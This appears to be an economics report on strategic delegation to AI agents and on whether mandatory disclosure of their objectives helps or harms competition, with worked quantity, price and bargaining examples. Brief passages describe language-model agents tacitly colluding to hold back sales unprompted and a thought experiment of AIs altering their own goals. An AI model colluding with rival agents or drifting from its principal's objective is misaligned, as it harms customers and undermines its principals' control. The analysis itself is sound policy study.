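# Does Mandatory Disclosure of AI Agents' Objectives Reduce or Increase Competitive Distortion?

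## Why a principal might distort an agent's objective, and what a disclosure rule can change

Strategic delegation means giving an agent an objective that differs from one's own in order to change how rivals behave. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why owners who want profit might reward their managers for sales. The same reasoning applies to a firm that lets an AI system decide what to sell, what to charge or what terms to accept. A rule requiring firms to disclose their AI agents' objectives could affect this tactic, which usually depends on rivals seeing the objective and believing it.

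In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, and each has an AI agent that decides how much to sell. The more they sell in total, the lower the price. Both owners want only profit, so each would seem to have good reason to tell its agent to maximise it.

Suppose one owner tells its agent to value sales revenue as well as profit. The agent then underweights production costs and sells more than a pure profit-seeker would. If the rival doesn't know about the instruction, the change only lowers the owner's profit. But if the rival's agent can read the instruction, it expects the firm to sell heavily whatever happens. Extra units would then fetch a low price, so the rival does best to cut back, and the aggressive firm gains sales. Putting a small weight on sales costs the owner almost nothing, because profit hardly changes near its peak, and the owner gains more than that from the rival's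 cutback.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked through this case with human managers. Each owner first decides how much weight its manager should put on profit and how much on sales. The managers, who know one another's incentives, then choose how much to produce. An owner gains from shifting its manager's incentives away from profit only if the rival's manager reacts to the change. Both owners face this temptation, and two firms with equal costs both end up with less profit than if their managers had pursued profit alone. Owners in the model delegate the decision instead of ordering a fixed quantity because they cannot foresee demand or costs exactly, and a firm would use an AI agent for much the same reason.

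The problem is specific to oligopolies, markets with a few sellers large enough to affect one another. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it tells its agent to maximize profit. As the number of firms grows, the reason to give an agent any other objective gradually disappears.

### Principals, agents and objectives

A principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. The agent is the AI system, or in older work the manager, that makes the competitive decisions. Its objective is whatever it pursues, which may be a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes), a written instruction or a pay formula. Objective distortion is the gap between the objective a principal gives its agent and the principal's own interest.

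AI researchers usually treat such a gap as an accident. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a machine trying to work out what a person wants from it. It attributes AI misalignment entirely to missing information, because someone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) starts from the same difficulty and gives conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete objective drives its principal's overall utility arbitrarily low.

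In strategic delegation, by contrast, the owner knows its own interest and deliberately gives the agent a different objective. Someone reading the disclosed objective may not be able to tell whether the difference is deliberate. An agent that overvalues sales could be the result of a competitive strategy or a badly written prompt, and rivals who believe the disclosure will respond the same way in either case.

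It may also be unclear whose objective an agent pursues. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that developers, platform providers and advertisers, whom they call "shadow principals", may shape an agent's behaviour without its user noticing. A firm that discloses the instruction it wrote may therefore disclose only part of what its agent pursues.

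### Commitment has to be visible

The idea that people can gain by limiting their own choices is older than the theory of managers' pay. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The bet helps him only if the seller knows about it and sees that the choice is to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A seller who doesn't know may hold out for $19,000, and the buyer must then walk away or pay $24,000 in total.

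Using an agent can commit a principal, as the bet does, in two ways. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or choose an agent with different incentives. In Schelling's example, a motorist settling a car insurance claim cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company, which has a reputation to protect in later cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), which includes this essay, Schelling went further and argued that it may be rational to choose an irrational agent. He also noted that a threat is useless if it never reaches its target.

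*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1989) applies the same logic to a monopolist facing a rival that might enter its market. Once the rival has entered, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so a rival that expects the monopolist to seek profit will enter. A manager with an established reputation for fighting can keep the rival out, and the monopolist then earns more than it would under a manager who cared only about profit.

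Commitments can be reversed. The seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. An owner who can rewrite its agent's instructions overnight has a similar problem, because rivals have little reason to trust the version on file. Delegation may do more to stop people from wavering. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments suggesting that people who hand a decision to an autonomous agent stick to a course of action they might otherwise have dropped halfway through.

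### Two measures of distortion

Competitive distortion is the change in market outcomes that distorted objectives cause. It differs from objective distortion, and it should be reported separately for principals and for customers or other outsiders, because what helps one group often hurts the other. The baseline for both kinds of distortion is the hidden-objective benchmark, the outcome when no rival can observe any agent's objective. In the two-firm example, an owner's best instruction under this benchmark is to maximize profit alone, because an instruction the rival cannot see will not make it retreat.

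If a disclosure rule makes both instructions public, both owners instruct their agents to value sales as well as profit. Objective distortion rises from zero, and both agents sell more. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the price and the firms' combined profits fall, and the firm with lower costs takes a larger share of production. Buyers benefit, but a regulator who judged the rule by counting distorted objectives would call it a failure.

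That result depends on the rival backing off. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when the best reply to a rival's aggression is to retreat. For example, if one of two ice cream vans at a fair brings twice its usual stock, the other does better to bring less. Actions are strategic complements when the best reply to aggression is more aggression. If one of two petrol stations on facing corners cuts its price, the other tends to cut its price too. For the same reason, a station that raises its price can expect the other to raise its own by at least part as much.

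With strategic complements, an owner gains from a less aggressive agent. In Fershtman and Judd's model of price competition, owners give their managers less incentive to pursue sales, so each manager sets a higher price and the rival raises its own in response. Prices move towards the monopoly level, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense. A disclosure rule that helped buyers in the first market would therefore harm them in this one.

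Strategic substitutes and complements can each arise whether firms choose quantities or set prices, as Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) warned in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which set out the distinction. Firms are in a market of complements if one firm's aggression raises the extra profit its rival would get from being slightly more aggressive too, and in a market of substitutes if it lowers that profit. Firms that choose quantities can be in a market of complements if, for example, a one per cent rise in price always loses the same percentage of sales. To classify American industries, Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, used three different measures because he thought no single one was likely to do it perfectly.

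### What a disclosure rule fixes

A disclosure rule must specify what firms reveal, when they reveal it, who can read it and who checks it, and two rules with the same title can differ on all four.

The disclosure may contain a reward function, a written instruction, or a fuller account that includes what a developer built in. The kind of objective also matters. A simple objective, such as a mix of profit and sales, depends only on market results and might fit on one line. Under a conditional objective, the agent behaves differently depending on rivals' disclosed objectives, so nobody can work out what it will lead to without reading those too.

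The main choice about readers is between public disclosure, which rivals and counterparties can read, and confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor, which rivals cannot read. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential filing, so it gives an owner no new way to influence them. Schelling mentions one arrangement in between, in which companies give trade secrets to a statistical bureau that publishes sums and averages and destroys the individual figures.

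Whether disclosure can affect behaviour depends on its timing. In Fershtman and Judd's model, managers know one another's incentives before they choose their output. A report that appears afterwards cannot change that choice, though rivals may use it to predict the next one. The order of disclosures can also matter. Schelling imagined two bargainers who send each other binding final offers by post. If the letters cross, each is stuck with a position the other cannot accept, and there is no sale. A rule that made every firm fix its agent's objective before seeing anyone else's could cause the same problem.

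Of the four, checking is the most awkward for anyone drafting a rule. It keeps firms honest, but it also makes a distorted objective believable, and rivals respond to the distortion only if they believe it. Before 2006, American companies were free to publish the details of their executives' pay. Few did, and Bloomfield cites evidence that rivals would not have found voluntary disclosures credible enough for a pay package to work as a commitment. A mandate with audits and penalties could provide the credibility that a firm cannot create alone.

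### The two opposed claims

People who favour disclosure argue first that hidden objectives can harm customers, who cannot take precautions against an agent's bias towards someone else's interest if they cannot see it. This is Stocker and Lehr's concern about shadow principals, although they add that transparency solves only part of the problem. Disclosure may also help competing principals. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often work out one another's objectives from experience, so some distortion will exist without any rule. If two principals are both losing money from this distortion, they might like to stop, and disclosure would let each check that the other had done so. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device, and cites earlier work in which acting through such agents supports a wide range of outcomes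 even when the parties meet only once.

If distorted objectives were keeping prices low, however, an agreement among sellers to drop them would raise prices for buyers. Fershtman and Judd observe that an owner who rewarded its manager for a competitor's profits might be breaking the law, because the reward would plainly help the firms collude.

The opposing view is that disclosure makes distortion profitable. Bloomfield calls the effect of pay disclosure the "weaponization" of executive pay. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that a contract rivals cannot observe does not commit a principal, provided everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Where those conditions fail, a hidden contract can still commit the principal to some degree. The conditions may fit software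 better than managers, since an AI agent has no salary to negotiate and no effort to withhold. If so, secrecy would remove most of the reason to distort an agent's objective, and a public register would restore it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) takes the worry to its limit in a thought experiment about very capable AI systems whose goals are partly visible to one another. Each system can gain a small advantage by replacing a little of its original goal with one that influences the others better. After enough rounds, the original goal has only a small weight left. The thought experiment is speculative and has no data behind it, but it clearly describes the pressure to modify goals.

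Both camps accept that rivals respond to what they can see. They disagree about whether principals who can see each other's objectives will settle or race, and sometimes about whether to measure success by honest objectives or by good outcomes for customers. Schelling noticed that two parties who both fear a stalemate may instead try to agree on secrecy. Mandatory public disclosure would rule out such an agreement.

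The report next gives numerical examples, first for a market where rivals choose quantities and then for markets where they set prices or bargain. It then covers whether rivals can rely on a disclosed objective and whether agents can condition on one another's objectives in practice. The remaining sections cover evidence from company disclosures and experiments, and then the choice of what to disclose and to whom, including existing and proposed laws.

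## Calculating the effect when rivals choose quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 100 minus the total units they sell, and each unit costs 40 to make. If they sell 40 units between them, the price is 60 and they earn a profit of 20 on each unit. Economists call this a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price.

As before, the owners set their agents' objectives first, and the agents then decide how much to sell. The two sides choose simultaneously at each stage. John Vickers used this setup in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, as did Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas (1987) in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. It is easiest to solve the second stage first, because an owner must predict what the agents will do before choosing an objective.

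### How an objective changes what an agent sells

An agent that gives a weight of 0.7 to profit and 0.3 to revenue counts revenue in full but only 0.7 of costs, because profit is revenue minus costs. The agent therefore acts as if each unit cost 28 (0.7 × 40), although the firm still pays 40.

Vickers used a different objective, profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. A bonus of 12 per unit also makes the agent treat a unit cost of 40 as 28, so it behaves exactly as it does with the weight on revenue. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) uses the bonus and notes that a mix of profit and revenue would not change its results. A disclosure form that covered only the weight on revenue would miss the bonus. If a product has no unit cost, as is nearly true of some software, revenue equals profit, so a weight on revenue has no effect,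 but a bonus still makes the agent sell more.

To decide how much to sell, the agent needs to predict its rival's sales. Suppose it acts on a cost of 28 and expects the rival to sell 20 units. If it sells *q* units, it expects a profit of 52 − *q* on each (100 − 20 − 28 − *q*), or *q* × (52 − *q*) in total. This total is zero when *q* is 0 or 52 and peaks halfway between, at 26. In general, the agent subtracts the rival's expected sales and the cost it acts on from 100, then sells half the result. It therefore sells half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from its rival, which makes the two firms' sales strategic substitutes.

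### The outcome with hidden and disclosed objectives

In the hidden-objective benchmark, both agents maximise profit using the true cost of 40. Each firm sells 20 units, because its best response to a rival selling 20 is (100 − 20 − 40) / 2 = 20. The price is 60 and each firm earns 400.

Buyers also gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 100 and the least keen only the price of 60, so the average gain is 20 per unit, or 800 across 40 units. Adding the firms' profits gives a total surplus of 1,600.

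Now suppose a rule makes objectives public, and only firm A has its agent treat the cost as 28. Once B's agent has read A's objective, the halving rule gives 28 units for A and 16 for B, at a price of 56. A earns 448 and B earns 256. Dixon (2007) points out in *Oligopoly Theory Made Simple* that a firm whose managers care partly about sales can earn more than a rival that cares only about profit.

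B's owner can do the same. The table shows A's profit first and B's second.

| | B undistorted | B treats cost as 28 |
|---|---|---|
| **A undistorted** | 400 / 400 | 256 / 448 |
| **A treats cost as 28** | 448 / 256 | 288 / 288 |

If B's agent is undistorted, A's owner earns 448 by distorting and 400 by not distorting. If B's agent is distorted, A's owner earns 288 by distorting and 256 by not distorting. A's owner earns more by distorting in both cases, and the same is true for B's owner, so both distort and earn 288 each, when they could have earned 400 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

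The owners could choose numbers other than 28. Against an undistorted rival, the best cut in the perceived cost is 15, which earns 450. Against a distorted rival, the best cut is 15 minus a quarter of the rival's cut. If A cuts by 15, B's best response is 11.25, and A's best response to that is about 12.2. The cuts converge to 12 each, where neither owner can gain by changing only its own agent's objective.

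| | Hidden objectives | Disclosed simple objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Cost each agent acts on | 40 | 28 |
| Units sold by each firm | 20 | 24 |
| Price | 60 | 52 |
| Profit of each firm | 400 | 288 |
| Consumer surplus | 800 | 1,152 |
| Total surplus | 1,600 | 1,728 |

Disclosure in this market increases objective distortion from zero to 12 per unit. Each of the two principals loses 112, and their customers gain 352. Total surplus is highest, at 1,800, when the price equals the cost of 40. Without disclosure the market falls 200 short of that maximum, and disclosure recovers 128 of the shortfall. Sklivas likewise found that when owners choose their managers' incentives, quantity competition moves closer to perfect competition.

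The weight on profit is a poor guide to the size of the distortion. If each unit cost only 10 to make, the equilibrium weight on profit in Fershtman and Judd's formula would be −0.8. Each firm would still make a profit, even though a negative weight looks like an instruction to lose money. The cut in perceived cost would be 18. In both cases, the cut is a fifth of the difference between 100 and the true cost.

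### Why a secret distortion does not pay

Suppose A's owner gives its agent the same objective but B cannot see it. B's agent expects an ordinary rival and sells 20 units. A's agent, acting as if its cost were 28, sells 26. The price falls to 54, and A earns 364, which is 36 less than if it had not changed the objective. B loses more than A does, earning 280.

If B can read the objective, its agent reduces its sales to 16 and A's profit rises from 364 to 448. The distortion therefore costs A 36, and making it visible gains A 84. The ratio of benefit to cost is much higher for a smaller distortion. A cut of 1 costs A's owner only 0.25 if nobody sees it, and adds about 6.4 to its profit if B's agent responds.

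An owner also has reason to cheat after disclosing. If both firms have published the distorted objective, B's agent will sell 24 units. A's owner could then secretly switch its agent back to maximising profit, sell 18 units and earn 324 instead of 288. The disclosed outcome holds only if owners cannot make this switch, or if rivals would find out in time to respond.

The table also suggests that owners might disclose their AI agents' objectives without a mandate. Each owner would like its own distorted objective to be visible, even though both would be better off if neither objective were visible. *Delegating Disclosure and Control* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2011) cites a model by Hughes and Williams in which firms voluntarily disclose their managers' contracts if doing so costs little.

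### Agents that learn from what their rivals sell

The calculation so far assumes that an objective stays hidden unless someone discloses it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows how a firm can profit from distortion without any disclosure. In the model, each of two firms enters its production cost into a software agent, and the agents then compete over many rounds. The agents learn by regret minimisation, which means that over time each does about as well as it would have done with the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Neither agent has access to the cost the other firm entered, and neither uses a strategy of punishing or rewarding the other. They respond only to what happened in earlier rounds.

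A firm that enters too low a cost makes its agent sell too much. The other agent gradually learns to sell less, as it would have done under disclosure. Kolumbus and Nisan use a smaller market, with an intercept of 1 and a cost of 1/2. Each firm earns 1/36 if both enter their true costs. In equilibrium both enter 2/5, and each firm's profit falls to 1/50. This 28 per cent loss matches the fall from 400 to 288 because the two examples are the same game in different units.

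If agents in a real market learn like this, prices may already be near 52, so a disclosure rule would change little and comparing 400 with 288 would overstate its effect. But the result is a mathematical limit that assumes the agents keep playing indefinitely with unchanged instructions. Where demand shifts every week or firms often rewrite prompts, the agents may never learn enough about each other, and disclosure would still matter. Disclosure would also make the retreat immediate, so a distortion would be profitable even if the agents met only once.

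Agents built on language models might not follow either calculation. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) had such agents make production and investment decisions in simulated markets. Their behaviour was neither random nor rigid, and the results challenge the usual view that successful collusion needs monitoring and enforcement. If agents jointly hold back sales without being asked to, profits under hidden objectives could be above 400, and customers would get less than 800 before any rule takes effect.

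### Fixed orders, uncertain costs and the order of moves

A's owner could also avoid the prisoner's dilemma by ordering its agent to sell exactly 20 units. B's owner would then have no reason to distort, since nothing it disclosed could make A's agent sell less, and its own best output would also be 20. Fershtman and Judd acknowledge that the ordinary outcome, with profits of 400, is therefore also an equilibrium if owners can give such orders and know demand and costs in advance. They think owners would probably settle on it because both earn more that way.

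Owners who delegate because they cannot foresee demand or costs would not want to fix their sales in advance, so the disclosed outcome is more plausible in volatile markets than in steady ones. In a steady market, publishing binding sales limits could help firms keep the price at 60, at their customers' expense.

Uncertainty about costs has a smaller effect in the other direction. If each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 30 or 50, and the two costs are unrelated, the equilibrium weight on profit rises from 0.70 to about 0.74 under Fershtman and Judd's formula. A fixed weight on revenue leads the agent to ignore more of the unit cost when that cost is high, so it encourages overselling when production is most expensive. If the firms' costs always move together, as they might if both buy the same fuel, the weight is about 0.73 and the distortion is slightly larger than with unrelated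 costs.

The conclusion that both principals lose also depends on the agents choosing at the same time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied agents that commit to quantities one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose. With two firms and the numbers used here, the first firm would earn 450 and the second 225 if neither distorted its agent's objective. If objectives are public, only the second firm distorts its agent's objective, with a bonus of 20 per unit. Because the second agent will then sell more, the first cuts its own sales from 30 units to 20. The first firm's profit drops to 200 and the second's rises to 300. Customers still benefit, as the price falls from 55 to 50, but the second firm now has a reason to support disclosure.

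### More firms and unequal firms

With *n* identical firms, each owner's equilibrium cut in perceived cost is 60(*n* − 1)/(*n*² + 1), from the formula in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos for agents that choose at the same time. The cut is zero for a monopolist, as expected.

| Firms | Cut in perceived cost | Price, hidden | Price, disclosed | Profit per firm, hidden | Profit per firm, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
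| 2 | 12.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 400 | 288 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 55.0 | 46.0 | 225 | 108 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 45.5 | 40.6 | 30 | 4 |

The cut is the same with three firms as with two. It equals the number of rivals multiplied by the profit left on each unit, and going from two firms to three doubles the number of rivals but halves that profit. Beyond three firms, the profit per unit shrinks proportionally faster than the number of rivals grows, so the distortion fades as more firms join. The price falls most with three firms, by 9, so a regulator shouldn't assume that disclosure has its strongest effect in the most concentrated markets.

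The share of profit that each firm loses to disclosure keeps growing as the number of firms rises, from 28 per cent with two firms to nearly 90 per cent with ten. With ten firms the amount lost is small, but firms with thin margins might still strongly oppose a rule that would barely change the price.

Firms are rarely identical, and disclosure favours the more efficient ones. Suppose B's unit cost is 50 while A's is still 40. With hidden objectives, A sells about 23 units and B about 13. With disclosed objectives, A's agent acts as if its cost were 24 and sells 32 units, while B's acts as if its cost were 44 and sells 12. A's share of sales rises from 64 to 73 per cent. Fershtman and Judd count this as an efficiency gain in addition to the higher output, because the lower-cost firm now makes more of the product. Firms with more influence over their rivals gain more from distortion, which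 is why Bloomfield looked separately at companies with large market shares when he tested the theory.

### Costs outside the model

The same advantage can push a weaker firm out of the market. If B's unit cost is 60 and objectives are hidden, A sells about 27 units, B sells about 7, and the price is 66.7. With disclosed objectives, A's owner has its agent act as if its unit cost were 20 and sell 40 units. The price falls to 60, B's unit cost, so B sells nothing. A's profit rises from 711 to 800. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that whenever the low-cost firm drives out the other in two-firm markets of this kind, total output is at least as high as it would have been without distortion, and the surviving firm earns at least as much.

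Customers are better off in that calculation only because B could come back, which forces A to keep selling 40 units to deter it. If B closes its factory and dismisses its staff, A's owner can tell its agent to maximise profit again, and the agent will sell 30 units at a price of 70. Consumer surplus would rise from 556 before disclosure to 800 while B could still return, then fall to 450 once it could not. An evaluation of the rule after its first year could therefore show a gain for customers even if they later end up worse off than before disclosure.

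Overheads, which the model leaves out, can cause the same problem for equally efficient firms. If two identical firms with unit costs of 40 each also had to spend 300 a year to stay in business, both could survive on profits of 400 but not on 288. One of them would eventually leave, or would never enter, and the other would charge the monopoly price of 70. Lower profits may also leave less money for research or new equipment, which a single-period model cannot show.

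Excess output can harm people who neither buy nor sell the product. Total sales rise from 40 units to 48 when both firms disclose distorted objectives, and total surplus rises by 128, or 16 for each extra unit. If making or using each extra unit causes more than 16 of damage to others, through pollution for example, the damage exceeds the gain in surplus. A regulator that looked only at prices would miss this harm because customers would still be paying less.

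## Calculating the effect when rivals set prices or bargain

Many firms set a price and sell as much as customers want at that price, instead of choosing a quantity. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Suppose two such firms sell similar but not identical products. Each firm's sales are 33, minus 2 times its own price, plus its rival's price. A firm that raises its price by 1 therefore loses 2 units of sales, and its rival gains 1. Neither firm has production costs, so profit is price times sales.

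### Price setting with hidden and disclosed objectives

If A's agent expects B to charge 11, it expects to sell 44 − 2*p* units at a price of *p*. Its profit is zero at a price of 0 or 22 and peaks halfway between, at 11. B's agent reasons the same way, so in the hidden-objective benchmark both firms charge 11, sell 22 units and earn 242. In general, a profit-maximising agent sets its price by adding 33 to the price it expects from its rival and dividing by 4. It charges 0.25 more for every 1 it expects its rival to add, so the two prices are strategic complements.

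Each owner can encourage the other firm to raise its price by giving its own agent an objective that visibly favors higher prices. Putting a weight on revenue has no effect when firms have no costs, but the owner can deduct a fixed amount from the agent's score for each unit sold. The agent then acts as if each unit cost that amount to produce, and it raises its price by half that amount for any given rival price.

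Suppose B's agent has a disclosed charge of 1.5. It will set a price of 9 plus a quarter of A's price, *p*, so A will sell 42 − 1.75*p* units. A's profit is zero at a price of 0 or 24 and peaks midway, at 12. An undistorted agent that expected B to set a price of 12 would set only 11.25, but A's owner can raise that by 0.75 with a charge of 1.5. B's owner faces the same calculation. With objectives disclosed, both agents therefore act as if each unit cost 1.5, and each firm sets a price of 12, sells 21 units and earns 252. Fershtman and Judd describe the distortion as a tax on the manager's spending on inputs, and their formula also gives a charge of 1.5 as the true unit cost approaches zero.

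The table shows A's profit first and B's second.

| | B undistorted | B acts on a cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A undistorted** | 242 / 242 | 250.9 / 243.1 |
| **A acts on a cost of 1.5** | 243.1 / 250.9 | 252 / 252 |

If only A distorts its agent's objective, A charges 11.8 and B charges 11.2. A gains 1.1, and B gains about eight times as much by raising its price less than A does. As in the quantity example, each owner earns more by distorting, whatever the other does. But here both earn more when both distort than when neither does, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. The firms' gain comes from customers, who pay an extra 1 on each of the 42 units they still buy and lose about 1 in total on the two units they give up. Customers lose 43 in all, while the firms gain only 20 between them.

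The price rise is modest because each agent responds to only a quarter of any change in its rival's price. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price of 16.5, so disclosure raises the price from 11 by less than a fifth of the difference. Sklivas also found that firms competing on price behave more like colluding firms when their owners choose managers' incentives strategically.

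As before, a secret distortion lowers A's profit, to 240.9, because B stays at 11. But an owner who disclosed the charge and then secretly removed it would earn 253.1 instead of 252, a gain of less than half a per cent, compared with more than 12 per cent when the firms chose quantities. Disclosed objectives that raise prices may therefore survive with weaker checks than those that lower prices.

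When rivals set prices, both owners prefer the distorted objectives. In the quantity example, owners who knew demand and costs in advance would both have preferred to give their agents fixed orders. This difference led Fershtman and Judd to suggest that their theory may be more relevant to firms selling differentiated products. Such firms also have a reason to welcome a disclosure mandate, so a regulator should be wary when a whole industry supports one.

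### Agents that are rewarded for a rival's results

A charge per unit is one of several ways to distort an agent's objective. In Miller and Pazgal (2001), *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, owners reward their agents for a combination of their own firm's profit and the rival's. The weight on the rival's profit can be negative, in which case the agent scores better when the rival does worse.

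With the demand used here, owners whose agents set prices each put a weight of one third on the rival's profit. This makes undercutting less attractive to the agent, because taking the rival's customers lowers a profit that counts towards the agent's score. If the same two firms choose quantities instead, each owner picks a weight of minus one fifth, and the agent sells more because lowering the rival's profit now raises its score. In both cases the price is 12.375 and each firm earns a profit of 255.2.

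| Price of each product | Hidden objectives | Disclosed charge or bonus per unit | Disclosed weight on rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set prices | 11.0 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Agents choose quantities | 13.2 | 12.2 | 12.4 |

When agents can be rewarded for relative profit, the outcome under disclosure is the same whether firms compete on price or quantity. The effect of disclosure still depends on how they compete, because disclosure raises the price from 11 in the first row and lowers it from 13.2 in the second.

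The results match because an owner is in effect choosing among the outcomes that the rival's agent will allow. If both owners can produce the same behaviour in their agents whether those agents set prices or quantities, the available outcomes are the same and so is the best choice. A weight on the rival's profit gives owners enough control for this because it changes how strongly an agent responds to its rival. In the price-setting case, it raises the agent's response to an increase of 1 in the rival's price from a quarter to a third. A charge or bonus per unit shifts the agent's price or quantity by the same amount whatever the rival does, so the two prices in the middle column are close but not equal. Miller and Pazgal point out that their result fails for the same reason when owners use Fershtman and Judd's mix of profit and sales.

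The match also fails for products that become more useful as more people use them, such as messaging apps. *Price vs. Quantity in duopoly with strategic delegation* found that with these network effects, price competition again leads to lower prices than quantity competition, even when owners reward relative profit.

Giving owners more freedom makes the outcome harder to predict. Miller and Pazgal prove that if owners can control both the level and the strength of an agent's response, any positive prices and sales consistent with demand can be an equilibrium. For example, if each agent in the price-setting market adds 2.75 times its rival's profit to its own and receives a bonus of 14.5 for each unit it sells, it will charge 1 plus fifteen sixteenths of its rival's price. Someone who read only about the bonus would expect low prices, but both firms charge 16 and earn 272, almost the monopoly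 profit. Neither owner can do better by changing its own agent's objective.

Low prices are possible too, but a shared price below 11 requires agents that cut their prices when a rival raises its own. Miller and Pazgal accept that some of the incentives needed to support particular outcomes may be unreasonable, and few owners would want their agents to respond to a rival in this way.

The drafters of a disclosure rule therefore have to consider which objectives to permit as well as which markets to cover. If owners could use only a weight on the rival's profit, a ban on positive weights would keep the price at 11 when firms set prices, and firms that set quantities could still use the negative weight that lowers their price from 13.2. Competition law may already forbid some positive weights. But price-setting firms could still reach a price of 12 by switching to a charge per unit, so the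 ban would need to cover that too.

### Bargaining over a fixed amount

A supplier and a retailer negotiating a contract face a different problem, because neither gains anything unless they agree. Suppose the deal is worth 100 and each side can send a plain agent or a tough one. A tough agent refuses anything less than 70. A plain agent expects an even split but will accept 30 if it can verify that the other agent is tough, and we assume for now that it won't otherwise.

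If objectives are hidden, a plain agent facing a tough one has no proof that its rival is tough, so it holds out for 50 and the two reach no deal. A tough agent never earns anything, so both principals send plain agents, which split the 100 evenly. If objectives are disclosed, the outcomes are as follows, with A's share first.

| | B plain | B tough |
|---|---|---|
| **A plain** | 50 / 50 | 30 / 70 |
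| **A tough** | 70 / 30 | 0 / 0 |

This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each principal wants to be tough if the other is plain, and plain if the other is tough. There are two stable outcomes in which one side takes 70, but the principals may have no way to agree on which side.

If the two principals must choose simultaneously and their positions are otherwise alike, the natural prediction is a mixed equilibrium, in which each sends a tough agent with some probability *x*. A plain agent earns 50 − 20*x* on average, because it gets 50 from a plain opponent and 30 from a tough one. A tough agent earns 70 − 70*x* on average. If one of these were higher, everyone would choose that type, so they must be equal, which happens when *x* is 0.4. Each side then earns 42 on average, and talks break down 16 per cent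 of the time (0.4 × 0.4), when both agents are tough. The principals don't have to randomise for this to apply, since 0.4 could instead be the share of principals in a large market who send tough agents.

Disclosure lowers each principal's average payoff by 8 compared with the hidden-objective benchmark. When a deal fails, anyone who depended on it, such as the retailer's customers, also loses. The losses grow quickly if tough agents demand more.

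| Tough agent's demand | Probability of being tough | Talks break down | Expected share for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

Greedier demands make toughness more common because a plain agent facing a demand for 90 gets only 10 by giving in. Its principal therefore loses little by being tough as well and risking no deal.

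### Simultaneous and sequential disclosure

Now suppose A must disclose its agent's objective first, and B can read it before choosing its own. A sends a tough agent. B gets 30 if it sends a plain agent and nothing if it sends a tough one, so it sends a plain one. Talks never break down, and the two sides share the full 100 instead of an average of 84. If each side were equally likely to go first, each would get 50 on average.

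The order of filing now decides who gets 70, so principals will race to file. In Schelling's version, where both sides can make absolutely binding offers, the first offer wins. He added that a party that cannot receive messages may have the advantage, since news of the other's commitment cannot deter it. In a public register, a firm could seek the same advantage by filing a tough objective without looking at anyone else's. A rule requiring each firm to confirm that it had read its counterparty's filing could stop firms from claiming ignorance.

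Exemptions can have a similar effect to going first. Schelling imagined a population in which only some people could make a binding oath, and noted that those people would have an advantage over the rest. If a disclosure rule with audits applied only to large firms, a large firm could prove that its agent was tough, but a small supplier could not. The small supplier would avoid some paperwork but might lose 20 out of every 100 in its negotiations.

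Going last can also be valuable if it means making the final offer. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, analysed a game in which both sides may commit to a minimum share before one of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The side making the offer gains nothing by committing, because it can wait to see the other's minimum and match it. Its opponent should then commit to taking nearly everything. In such a negotiation, simultaneous disclosure need not lead to breakdowns, though the split can be very uneven. Participants in their experiment chose commitments much closer to an even split.

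### How far the bargaining result depends on its assumptions

Evolutionary models, in which behaviour that earns more becomes more common, give some support to the assumption that agents yield only to verified toughness. Heifetz and Segev, in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, found that a bias towards toughness can raise a bargainer's real payoff when the opponent observes it and adjusts. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) studied a game in which one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. In this game, evolution eliminates responders who are committed to rejecting low offers, as long as the side making the offer cannot directly observe that commitment.

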